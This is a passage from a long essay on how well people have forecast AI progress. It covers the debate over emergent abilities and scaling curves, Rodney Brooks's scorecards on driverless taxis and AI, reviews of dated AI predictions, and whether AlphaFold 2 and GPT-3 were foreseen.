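The best-known objection came from Gwern, though people sometimes credit Yudkowsky with it because he adopted it immediately. Gwern said that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its Penn Tree Bank score. In Gwern's figures, a model that needs 0.95 bits to encode each character is a toy, one that needs 0.90 is largely useless and one that needs 0.80 is useful. Gwern said the chart did not show at what score a model could break into computers, which ability would appear next and at what size, or how much a further small improvement would be worth.

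Christiano offered to forecast any benchmark, industry or concrete ability his opponents named. He also thought the sudden spikes in ability that Gwern mentioned were basically artefacts of measurement, an idea other researchers tested two years later. The participant who had posted the chart found it a little suspicious that the things said to jump were always hard to measure.

Christiano also wanted Yudkowsky to assign probabilities to the surprises he expected. Someone who thinks trend breaks are common should give them higher probabilities than someone who expects trends to continue, and both forecasts can later be compared with the number of breaks that occur. Suppose Yudkowsky gives each of five possible breaks a 20% chance and Christiano gives each 5%, and that the five are independent. If none happens, that result was about 2.4 times as likely under Christiano's probabilities as under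 Yudkowsky's (0.95⁵ is 0.77, 0.8⁵ is 0.33). If exactly one happens, that result was about twice as likely under Yudkowsky's (0.41 against 0.20). Five cases would do little to settle the disagreement, though fifty might settle much of it.

Yudkowsky agreed that he would have to bet on many trends at once, since in 2015 he could not have named Go as the one about to break. But he expected that he and Christiano would start from much the same odds on any particular trend. They found one clear disagreement, over how soon AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano complained that AlphaGo and GPT-3 can't count in favor of a view that yields the same forecasts as its rival, which seems fair.

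### Predictable loss and surprising skills

The technical question behind this dispute is whether a smooth loss curve reveals which abilities will appear. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argue in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that it does not. They compare loss to a seasonal average and a single skill to the weather on one day. Any one task is a tiny part of the text a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss barely moves.

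They give two examples besides GPT-3's arithmetic. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing earns 25%, every version of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, while the full version, with 280 billion, scored 60%. Google's program-writing model improved very little as it grew a hundredfold to 68 billion parameters, but when Google doubled its size to 138 billion, the share of its programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13%.

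Ganguli and colleagues also describe a kind of surprise unrelated to the shape of a curve. People can type anything into a language model, so nobody knows all its abilities until somebody happens to ask for them. Forecasters cannot extrapolate scores for an ability that nobody has thought to test. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject.

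### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave these sudden skills their usual name. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph, scores stay near the level of guessing until models reach a certain size and then rise well above it. These are some of their examples:

| Ability | Smallest model that showed it | Parameters | Training operations |
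|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 26 subjects | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 30 subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

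The threshold depends on how developers train a model as well as on the ability. Chinchilla managed its MMLU subjects with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, after training on more text with similar computing power.

The last row shows that a flat line can be misleading. GPT-3 did no better than chance on that test, called Word in Context. Brown and colleagues suspected GPT-3's design and suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google instead kept the basic design and made PaLM much larger, and PaLM beat chance. A bigger model was enough in this case, although experts had expected to need a new method. This counts against the view that surprises come mainly from inventions.

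By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability by extrapolating smaller models' scores on the same test, but they might be able to predict it from other measurements.

### How all-or-nothing scoring makes a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps come from how tests are scored. Many tests give a mark only if the entire answer is correct. If a model's loss on each token of the answer is ℓ, its chance of getting one token right is e^(−ℓ). If errors are independent, its chance of getting all L tokens right is e^(−Lℓ). A steady fall in ℓ can therefore produce a sudden rise in the score.

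Take a task with ten steps that must all succeed:

| Chance that each step succeeds | Loss per step, in nats | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 7.0 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 9.0 | 35% |
| 0.97 | 0.030 | 9.7 | 74% |

The loss falls by a factor of about three and a half from each row to the next, which is the kind of regular progress that a scaling law describes. The number of correct steps rises gradually from 7 to 9.7. But an examiner who gives credit only for fully correct answers sees the model go from almost always failing to being fairly reliable.

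Schaeffer and two colleagues tested this idea on models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of marking whole answers, the models improved smoothly rather than in a jump. When they kept the strict marking but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. Earlier tests had too few questions to distinguish a low score from zero.

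They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many contributors. Over 92% of the emergent abilities identified there appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives full credit on a multiple-choice question if the model ranks the correct option highest. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps under the multiple-choice rule vanished when the team used the Brier score instead. Finally, they produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough measure.

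People may also be biased in which tests they write. A participant in the 2021 discussion suggested that contributors to BIG-Bench would prefer tasks that small models fail and large ones are beginning to manage. That selection would make progress appear to speed up.

This supports much of what Christiano said about spikes, but it does not rule out Yudkowsky's threshold. Someone who needs a correct sum has no use for one with seven digits right out of ten, so usefulness can jump even when the cause is gradual. The jump is also harder to forecast than the formula suggests, because small errors multiply. On a task of 100 steps, a success rate of 97% per step gives a 5% chance of finishing, 98% gives 13% and 99% gives 37%. A forecaster who misjudges the rate per step by one percentage point may therefore misjudge the chance of finishing by a factor of nearly three.

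### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They did not think this explained everything, since some jumps occur on classification tasks, where an answer has no intermediate steps. The finding also did not enable anyone to predict the model size at which a jump would occur. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists also thought the 2023 work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

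Later experiments gave this view some support. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks models' performance on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam during training. Accuracy, the probability given to the right answer and the Brier score all improved abruptly once loss fell below a certain level. This conflicts with the LaMDA result, where using the Brier score had removed the jumps. The finding also helps forecasters, because loss is predictable, but they still have to find the critical level for each ability.

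*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shifted at the same time in small models. It argues that one badly chosen measure could not make all the others jump at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and inside models during a single training run. They do not yet know which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in the mechanism.

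*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump still appears when researchers change the scoring method, reword the prompt, and analyze easy and hard questions separately. It also recommends looking for a change inside the model that would explain the jump. Few of the abilities in Wei and colleagues' list had gone through all of these checks when people began citing them as proof that AI progress is unpredictable.

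### Forecasting abilities before training

A more direct test is to predict a model's abilities before it exists. In its technical report of March 2023, OpenAI described doing this for GPT-4. It forecast the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also forecast results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth as much computing power as GPT-4.

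OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Within each group it averaged the logarithm of the success rate, which changes more smoothly than the rate itself, and fitted a power law. The forecast was very accurate for the group whose results OpenAI displayed and nearly as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

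So forecasting a particular skill is possible, at least for a company that has a series of similar models and can already measure some success in the small ones. The 15 problems that OpenAI left out matter most for the dispute, because when small models lack a skill entirely, there is no curve to extend. In the same report, extrapolation failed on a test of judging whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

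Outsiders cannot train a series of models like OpenAI's, so in 2024 Yangjun Ruan and two colleagues used about 100 models that others had released. They fitted smooth curves to the results of the weaker models, and the curves gave good estimates for the stronger ones, even on several supposedly emergent tasks. However, the stronger models already existed, so the researchers tested their method only on known results.

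Scores on multiple-choice exams have been hard to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain that this is because a model's score depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong option 0.01, so it chooses correctly. A larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05, so it gets the question wrong even though it gives the right answer twice the probability.

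The team measured this effect with five families of models and twelve exams. On one science exam, the raw log-probability of the right answer rose reliably with computing power for about 90% of questions (a correlation above 0.75). When the team compared the right answer only with the other options, that held for just 40%, and marking answers simply right or wrong lowered the share further. Using the Brier score did not restore the lost predictability. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo all worked on this study, which limits what they had argued a year earlier by showing that a smoother score can remove a jump without making the result predictable.

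In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) forecast a ceiling for each amount of computing power, meaning the score that only the best few models exceed. They collected results for about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks, fitted a curve to the earlier models and checked it on later ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models under the curve was within two percentage points of the intended share. In mathematical reasoning, the best models scored higher each year with the same computing power, so a curve fitted to earlier models would have underestimated progress.

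Results on new benchmarks are even harder to predict. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude to estimate how well AI systems would do on a test, given each system's name and a few public facts. On eight benchmarks released after Claude's training data ended, and without sample questions, its estimates ranked the systems little better than their release dates did. In trial runs for a forecasting competition, the estimates did lower the Brier score on hidden benchmarks to about 0.20, compared with 0.25 for guessing 50% every time. It helps to know that newer systems tend to be better, but in late 2026 forecasters still had little else to go on for an unfamiliar test.

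### A forecast about being surprised

Even if nobody can name the next jump, people can still estimate how often jumps will surprise them. One participant in the 2021 discussion guessed that in 2022 researchers would find at least two abilities that rose abruptly with model size, and that they would find at least 100 by 2030. Wei and colleagues listed dozens within a year, although the dispute over measurement makes it hard to know how many should count.

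Metaculus asks forecasters a similar question, *Will AI progress surprise us by predictions of AGI jumping sharply?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. As of December 2024, 526 forecasters had taken part, and their combined forecast was 80%.

That is a forecast about other forecasts. The predictions could jump sharply after a breakthrough, but also because users reread old evidence or different people joined in. Even an advance on the scale of AlphaFold 2 might hardly move the predicted date if users already expected it or thought it had little to do with general intelligence.

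A forecaster can consistently be 80% sure of changing their mind. If they knew which way, they should change it now, but they may expect a large revision without knowing its direction, or expect a small move one way while allowing for an unlikely big move the other way. For example, an 80% chance that the expected date will move three years earlier offsets a 20% chance that it will move twelve years later. Forecasters can therefore accept the 80% on Metaculus and still think the current date for AGI is the best available estimate. The figure also doesn't indicate what the surprise will be.

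## The view that predicted advances usually arrive late

Yudkowsky's argument was about advances that nobody can name beforehand, but people also predict many advances by name and date, and these usually fail to arrive on time. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has kept a list of 20 forecasts about driverless cars that industry executives had made by March 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he reports that 18 had come due and that none had come true, even late.

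Brooks (2025) gives similar examples from medicine. In 2011, after IBM's Watson program beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the company spoke of offering an assistant for doctors in as little as 18 months. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main developers of deep learning, said it would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training as radiologists. Radiologists now use deep learning tools, but Brooks thinks the world needs more radiologists than ever.

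A forecaster who uses this record as a base rate will conclude that most advances confidently predicted for the next year will probably arrive later. In December 2020 that was good advice about companies' promises for 2021, but it was less useful for estimating the chance of a result that nobody had promised.

### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks published his own forecasts on 1 January 2018, because he thought the press and the public expected driverless cars, intelligent machines and settlements on Mars far too soon. He promised to grade them every January until 2050, when he will be 95. They take three forms:

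- "no earlier than" a given year (NET);
- "by" a given year (BY);
- "not in my lifetime" (NIML), which Brooks defines as not before 2050.

Some entries combine the first two into a window. When a date arrives, Brooks colours it green if he was right, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if too optimistic. He uses a paler blue for events that he correctly said would not happen before a certain year but that still haven't happened years later. In 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing", for achievements that look like the one he described but depend on people working out of sight.

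A "no earlier than" forecast can fail only if the event comes early, so it counts as correct even if the event never happens. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every entry would have an excellent record so far. A window is much riskier because the event has to happen within the predicted years.

### The entries in 2021 and 2026

Brooks's table on cars has 18 entries and his table on AI and robotics has 14. The counts below use his own verdict on an entry where he gives one and the dates where he doesn't.

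| State of the entry | Cars, January 2021 | Cars, January 2026 | AI, January 2021 | AI, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right so far | 1 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Too pessimistic | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Too optimistic | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hemming and hawing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Still open | 17 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

All six correct car entries are "no earlier than" forecasts. Most of the correct AI entries are about people's views of AI. Three are predictions that academics, the technical press and then the popular press would start discussing the limits of deep learning. A fourth is that people would stop treating the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, as a measure of progress. Two more are right because nobody has demonstrated a robot that can navigate a cluttered house with steps, or one that can carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door.

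In the remaining correct entry, Brooks predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers would already have published papers about it by 2018. He counts this as correct because large language models became that big thing in 2023 and build on a paper from June 2017. He admits that he had no idea it would be language models and that he was lucky with the date. His scoring is also generous, since language models are a form of deep learning and he had predicted something beyond it.

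Brooks has one red mark in these tables. He had predicted that venture capitalists would not see through start-ups that merely added deep learning to an existing product until 2021 at the earliest. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) concedes that many investors already had, and he blames the error on his frustration with them.

By 2026 he thought his predictions had held up well but had been slightly too optimistic overall. For example, fans of electric cars had called him a pessimist for predicting that the cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027, but their share was under 8.5% in the first nine months of 2025.

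Brooks says he nearly made a bad mistake by predicting when Bitcoin would fall to $200. Its price had passed $14,000 the day before he published, which seemed insane to him, but he left the forecast out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrencies. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket surprised him most. It had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, a growth rate of 38% a year, which he calls very high for any complex technology. He had made no forecast about it, so it did not affect his score.

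Brooks (2026) has since retired the tables, partly because few dated entries remain and partly because many technologies have developed in ways nobody expected in 2018. He will keep writing the yearly reviews.

### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Five of Brooks's predictions concern driverless taxis. One, that they would not serve every street of Cambridgeport in Massachusetts and Greenwich Village in New York before 2035, is still open. Progress at Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the field in the United States, has cast doubt on the other four.

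| Service Brooks described | No earlier than | What Waymo has done |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed stops in one major city, with limits on weather and time of day | 2021 or 2022 | Opened rides with nobody at the wheel to the public in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, in October 2020 |
| A wider area in 10 major cities, with cars that people also drive at other times | 2025 | Reached 14 cities by September 2026, though not with dual-use cars |
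| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Would need to more than triple its cities by the end of 2027 |
| Any pick-up and drop-off point in part of a major city | 2032 | Offered something close to this in San Francisco in 2024 |

(The 2021 scorecard gives 2022 as the date for the first entry and the later ones give 2021, although Brooks says he has never altered the original text.)

Waymo has grown faster than Brooks expected even in January 2026, when it operated in five cities and had promised to add five more that year. Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 on 2 September. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that the company expanded its service area in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San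 Francisco Bay Area within a single week in late October.

Brooks concedes that the San Francisco service looks and feels like the one he predicted for 2032, eight years early. He files it under hemming and hawing because the cars can call on remote staff, which he believes happens every few miles. He had already written in January 2019 that a driverless taxi must have no human driver in the car or operating it remotely, so he didn't invent this condition to rescue the forecast. But Waymo's staff advise the cars rather than steer them, for example by telling one to go around a lorry that isn't going to move. A neutral judge with only the 2018 wording could reasonably mark the 2032 entry wrong, and perhaps the first one as well. Brooks's best defence is that the cars still choose where to stop, sometimes half a block from his house.

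### From a demonstration to a product

Brooks expects delay mainly because a product has to work all day, among people who don't know its limits and at a price customers will pay, while a demonstration has to work only once, in conditions the developer chose. Driverless taxis were supposed to be cheap because they needed no driver, but the remote staff who watch and advise them reduce that saving, as do the employees who tow, clean and recharge them. Brooks therefore thinks the rate of human intervention will decide whether the business survives.

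Rare events make the problem worse. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm. They passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and the requests piled up. Stationary cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service.

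To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a thousand cars each send a request for help once every ten minutes, and each request takes half a minute to answer. On average, 50 people are busy answering. If a power cut makes every car send a request once a minute, the company needs 500. A small trial would not reveal this problem, because a few staff can handle a few cars in almost any conditions. Waymo responded by updating the cars to act more decisively in power cuts, but complaints continued. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes public scrutiny the following July over power-cut malfunctions and traffic jams on Independence Day.

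Brooks thinks observers miss such problems because they judge machines as they judge people. Seeing a person do one difficult task gives a fair idea of what else that person can do, but the same inference about a machine is often badly wrong. Observers also underestimate how long organisations take to replace things that work. Engineers intended IPv6, a new internet addressing system, to replace the old one by about 2003, but in 2024 the old one still carried more than half of the world's traffic.

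### Predictions about 2025

Brooks graded mainly his own forecasts, while Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, collects other people's and reviews them every year. In *2025 in AI predictions* she graded twelve forecasts about 2025 from the previous three years. One was clearly correct, one was partly correct, and ten failed. Nine of those ten had overestimated AI.

Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Taylor marked this mostly false but noted that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to judge. One user of the social network X expected AI to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of academic knowledge, by the end of the year, but the best score Taylor found was 37.2%. Another thought that Manus, an AI agent, would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. A forecast that a model as good as OpenAI's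 o3 would run in 256 gigabytes of memory by the third quarter missed by only a few months.

Some verdicts depend heavily on the grader. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor called this false "in the relevant sense" because she did not think the number of lines was the right measure, but a grader who counted lines might have disagreed. The yearly State of AI Report (2026) graded its own ten forecasts from 2025 and counted two hits, three misses and five partial hits.

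Taylor also warns of a selection effect. People who publish striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect fast progress, since a prediction that little will change is hardly worth posting. Her collection is a convenience sample, so it can't show how wrong AI researchers are as a group.

This effect can make a well-informed group look foolish. Suppose an advance will arrive in 2030 and eleven forecasters each name a different year from 2025 to 2035, so that their average is exactly right. A reviewer who collects predictions about 2025 will find only one, and it will be wrong. The same will happen in each of the next four years. The forecasters who named years after 2030 will be just as wrong, but they won't appear in those reviews.

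### Whether "not yet" shows skill

The one prediction that Taylor judged clearly correct came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models. He had said that by the end of 2025 no single AI system would manage more than four of a list of hard tasks, such as following the plot of an unfamiliar film. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions about 2025 as correct.

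Marcus's high share of correct denials is weak evidence of insight, because bold claims often fail anyway. Taylor's review includes ten predictions of a notable advance, and nine of them failed. Someone who knew nothing about AI and denied all ten would have been right 90% of the time. Marcus chose different questions and graded himself, so his score isn't strictly comparable with that 90%. Several of his verdicts also lack clear resolution criteria, such as that GPT-5 was underwhelming or that the economics of AI look dubious.

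A better test is whether the sceptic can pick out the claims that will come true. Suppose one bold claim in ten comes true. A forecaster who gives all ten a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.09. One who gives 60% to the claim that comes true and 5% to each of the others does better, scoring 0.018. Brooks's tables can't be scored this way because he gave no probabilities, but his date windows come closest to such a test. His forecasts were informative in 2018, when executives were promising driverless cars within three years and he said they would take longer.

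Optimistic forecasts are sometimes right. Among the forecasts for 2026 that Taylor collected, AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by the middle of the year. By METR's measure, Claude Opus 4.6 could do this by February at a 50% success rate, but not at 80%. That difference is another form of the gap Brooks describes between a demonstration and a dependable product.

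### Research, deployment and failed denials

Brooks says he was forecasting the separate speeds of new research, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the whole economy, which he thinks people wrongly assume are the same. His evidence for delay is strongest for machines that must work among people and traffic. Research results have a more mixed record. AlphaFold 2 came about eight years before AlQuraishi expected such accuracy, and Kokotajlo's dates were more often too late than too early. Software can also spread quickly once it works, because a company can offer it to millions of people through a web page without building a fleet or getting permits from each city.

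Sceptics have done worst when they denied that software would improve or matter. In 2023 Taylor asked language models to write 20 words with certain words repeated two or three times in a row. She expected that even if they solved this puzzle, they would still fail at something similar that people find easy. She now says she underestimated them, mainly because she did not foresee how much they would gain from reasoning before they answer. In January 2024 Brooks warned that another "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, might come soon (Los Angeles Times, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, 2024). By Todd's figures, the revenue of leading AI companies more than tripled that year.

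Brooks's worst misjudgement was in his January 2021 review. He wrote that AI had reached no big milestones in 2020 and that he saw no real candidate for the next big thing. He compared GPT-3 to a ouija board and said its random rants would keep it out of any serious product. He called AlphaFold 2 a real push forward on proteins but thought it did not advance AI at all. Less than two years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, built on an improved version of GPT-3. Brooks later counted ChatGPT and its relatives as the next big thing he had predicted.

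## Whether GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 were foreseen

Brooks judged GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 after both had appeared. Checking whether anyone foresaw them requires looking at what people had published before GPT-3 came out in May 2020 and AlphaFold 2 in November 2020. There is much more to look at for AlphaFold 2, because protein researchers had been publishing scores for structure predictions since 1994, while hardly anyone had been tracking the ability that made GPT-3 famous.

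### The size of the CASP jumps

The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) charts the best team's median GDT on the hardest proteins at each contest from 2006 to 2020. Nielsen (2023) notes in *How is AI impacting science?* that winners in the 2010s typically scored between 30 and 50 before DeepMind entered. AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) reports best scores of around 40 in 2016, just under 60 in 2018 and 87 in 2020.

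Two other series start at different levels. CASP averages the score of the best model any team submitted for each hard protein, which gives higher figures. Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* tracks the best median score across all proteins, including easy ones.

| Measure (GDT) | Earlier scores | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best team's median, hardest proteins | 30 to 50 in the 2010s | about 40 | 59 | 87 |
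| Best models from any team, hard proteins | – | 52.9 | 65.7 | about 85 |
| Best team's median, all proteins | 47 in 1994, about 60 in 2002 | about 60 | over 66 | 92.4 |

(The 2020 figure in the second row is the end of CASP's trend line for difficult proteins, not an average.)

AlphaFold 2 came centuries early if the baseline is completely flat, and less than a year early if the baseline is only the 2018 jump. A careful forecaster would have chosen a baseline between these two. On all proteins, the best median score rose 13 points in the 22 years to 2016, or about 0.6 a year. At that rate, the first AlphaFold's gain of 6 points or so equalled about ten years of progress, and AlphaFold 2's further 26 points equalled about 45. AI Impacts would call AlphaFold 2's gain a moderate discontinuity.

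AlQuraishi used a shorter baseline in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, an essay he wrote in 2018 just after the first AlphaFold won. He compared its mean score on hard proteins with the average gain per contest from 2012 to 2016, and found that it had made about 1.8 contests' worth of progress in one. That is 3.6 years of progress in two. If the rise from 40 to 59 was worth 1.8 contests, an ordinary contest added between 10 and 11 points. AlphaFold 2's further 28 points were then worth about 2.7 contests, or a little over five years of progress in two. (This mixes his means with the medians in the table, so it is only a rough figure.)

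The shorter baseline is a better guide to what a forecaster could have known in 2018, because the field had changed. Teams had begun comparing each protein with its evolutionary relatives to find amino acids that tend to mutate together, since these probably lie close to each other in the folded shape. Then teams added deep learning. AlQuraishi pointed out that the gain between 2014 and 2016 was about as large as the first AlphaFold's, though it made few headlines. By the end of 2018, anyone following CASP could extrapolate from two large gains in a row.

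### What specialists expected after 2018

AlQuraishi wrote that if the trend continued with AlphaFold included, the mean score might reach about 85 in two more contests, by 2022. But he saw no real reason to believe that it would continue without new ideas. Laboratories were not producing new protein structures any faster, and DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event.

AlphaFold 2 reached that level in 2020, two years earlier than the extrapolation implied. The extrapolation was still closer than AlQuraishi's own judgement, which was that scores would pass 90 in the late 2020s. That judgement is also weaker evidence of what he thought at the time, because he left it out of the 2018 essay and first wrote it down in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, after he knew the result. Some people on Twitter quoted the 2018 essay as a successful prediction, but AlQuraishi told them it wasn't one.

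His extrapolation of the whole field's progress did fit every team except DeepMind. In 2018 he expected a typical error of about 4 ångströms by 2022, and the second-best team of 2020 was roughly on course for that. AlphaFold 2's typical error was 1.6 ångströms.

Trends in hardware and data would not have helped forecasters much either. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors, a modest amount by 2020 standards. The training data included about 170,000 known structures from a public database. Nielsen describes later experiments with OpenFold, a near-copy of AlphaFold 2 that researchers could retrain. Trained on only 1,000 structures, it did slightly better than the first AlphaFold, and with 10,000 it came close to the full version. So the data had been sufficient for years. AlQuraishi was right that progress depended on new ideas, but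 he underestimated how soon DeepMind would have them.

Many specialists had also expected the final gains in accuracy to come from simulating the physics of the molecule. AlQuraishi says he might have called an error of 1.6 ångströms impossible without such simulation. CASP's organisers had made the same assumption in 2008, when they added a category for refining rough models with physics-based methods. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that the assumption was probably wrong, since no refined model came near the accuracy that AlphaFold 2 achieved directly.

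The biologist Venki Ramakrishnan said in DeepMind's announcement that the advance had come decades before many people in the field would have predicted. He cited no forecasts, and the one AlQuraishi had published was two years too late. But both suggest that specialists expected AlphaFold 2 later than it came. Driverless-car forecasts were too early, so their record may be a poor guide to forecasts of research results.

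### A question that AlphaFold 2 narrowly failed

Metaculus had a question on whether a breakthrough in predicting protein structure would come before 2031. The community prediction, which combines the forecasts of all users, was above 80% from early 2019. This looks like foresight about both the field and the kind of result.

It is much weaker evidence about the date. Six CASP contests remained before the deadline, from 2020 to 2030. If each had the same chance of producing the breakthrough, an overall chance of 80% implies 1 − 0.2^(1/6), or about 24%, for each contest. If users expected the chance to grow over the decade, they would have given 2020 less than that. They were probably surprised that the breakthrough came so early.

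Officially, it did not happen in 2020, because the question required a score of 90 on the hardest proteins and AlphaFold 2 scored 87. Its median score over all proteins, 92.4, would have been enough. By 2022, when Metaculus' *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?* appeared, users thought a qualifying result by 2031 was almost certain, but they were then forecasting only a three-point improvement on what most specialists already called a solution.

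A threshold of 90 was sensible because it was the informal standard for matching laboratory results. But the hardest proteins tend to have the least reliable laboratory structures, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that this may account for part of the lower score. For one protein, the best computed model agreed better with the raw laboratory data than the laboratory's own structure did. A program could therefore lose points for a correct prediction, which whoever wrote the question in 2018 probably did not anticipate.

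Resolution criteria like these stop people from redefining success afterwards, but the official answer can then differ from what people wanted to know. A question writer can reduce that risk by asking about several thresholds, say 70, 80 and 90, or by adding a second question that a panel of specialists decides. Forecasts on both kinds of question would have shown whether forecasters doubted that programs would become useful or only that they would reach a particular number.

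### Why no question captured GPT-3

It is hard to say what a correct forecast of GPT-3 would have looked like. People who write forecasting questions need a number that somebody will publish, so they usually pick an existing benchmark. But people did not track progress in few-shot learning from year to year.

In the closest Metaculus question, *Best Penn Treebank perplexity of 2019?*, Filan (2019) asked in January 2019 how low the best score on that benchmark would go by the end of the year. The 33 forecasters settled on 39.6, but the official answer was 50.1. Lower is better, so they appeared to have expected too much progress.

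The error came mostly from how the question defined progress. GPT-2, which OpenAI published a month after the question opened, scored 35.8, so the official answer cannot have counted it. It was probably ineligible because it had been trained on web pages rather than the benchmark's own training text. The community prediction missed the official answer by 10.5 points but GPT-2's score by only 3.8. Forecasters may have had a fair idea of what language models would do in 2019 but not of which models would count.

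Even a perfect forecasting question about perplexity would have given little warning of few-shot learning. But early in 2020, Metaculus users did anticipate a large increase in the number of model parameters. Gwern's guess of about 100 billion was within a factor of two of GPT-3's 175 billion, although GPT-3 was more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network.

GPT-3 also did not need an unheard-of amount of computing. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, it used about twice as much as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had in 2017, and cost perhaps $5 million. A forecaster could have known that a large laboratory was able to train such a model. It was harder to tell whether one would choose to, especially for those who, like Gwern, doubted that much larger models would be worth building.

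Gwern credits OpenAI with forecasting the gains from size but calls few-shot learning unpredicted. One hint of it was that GPT-2 could already attempt tasks such as summarising a text without special training. Another came from DeepMind, where researchers had trained systems with memory on series of related tasks and found to their surprise that the systems learned how to learn. Matthew Botvinick, who worked on this, described it as "something that just happens". Someone who took both hints seriously might have expected a larger GPT-2 to pick up tasks from examples, but no one seems to have published a dated forecast saying so. OpenAI's willingness to pay for the model shows that it expected something worthwhile, but not that it predicted few-shot learning.

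GPT-3 was slow to gain recognition even after its paper came out, and a panel asked in June 2020 whether a breakthrough had just happened might well have said no. But when the AI Index asked experts for the most impressive advance of 2020, they named AlphaFold and GPT-3 far more often than anything else.

GPT-3 thus supports Yudkowsky's side of the argument better than AlphaFold 2 does. Extrapolation predicted GPT-3's loss and, very roughly, its size, but no public forecast included the reason people cared about it.

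### AlphaGo and the value of a hint

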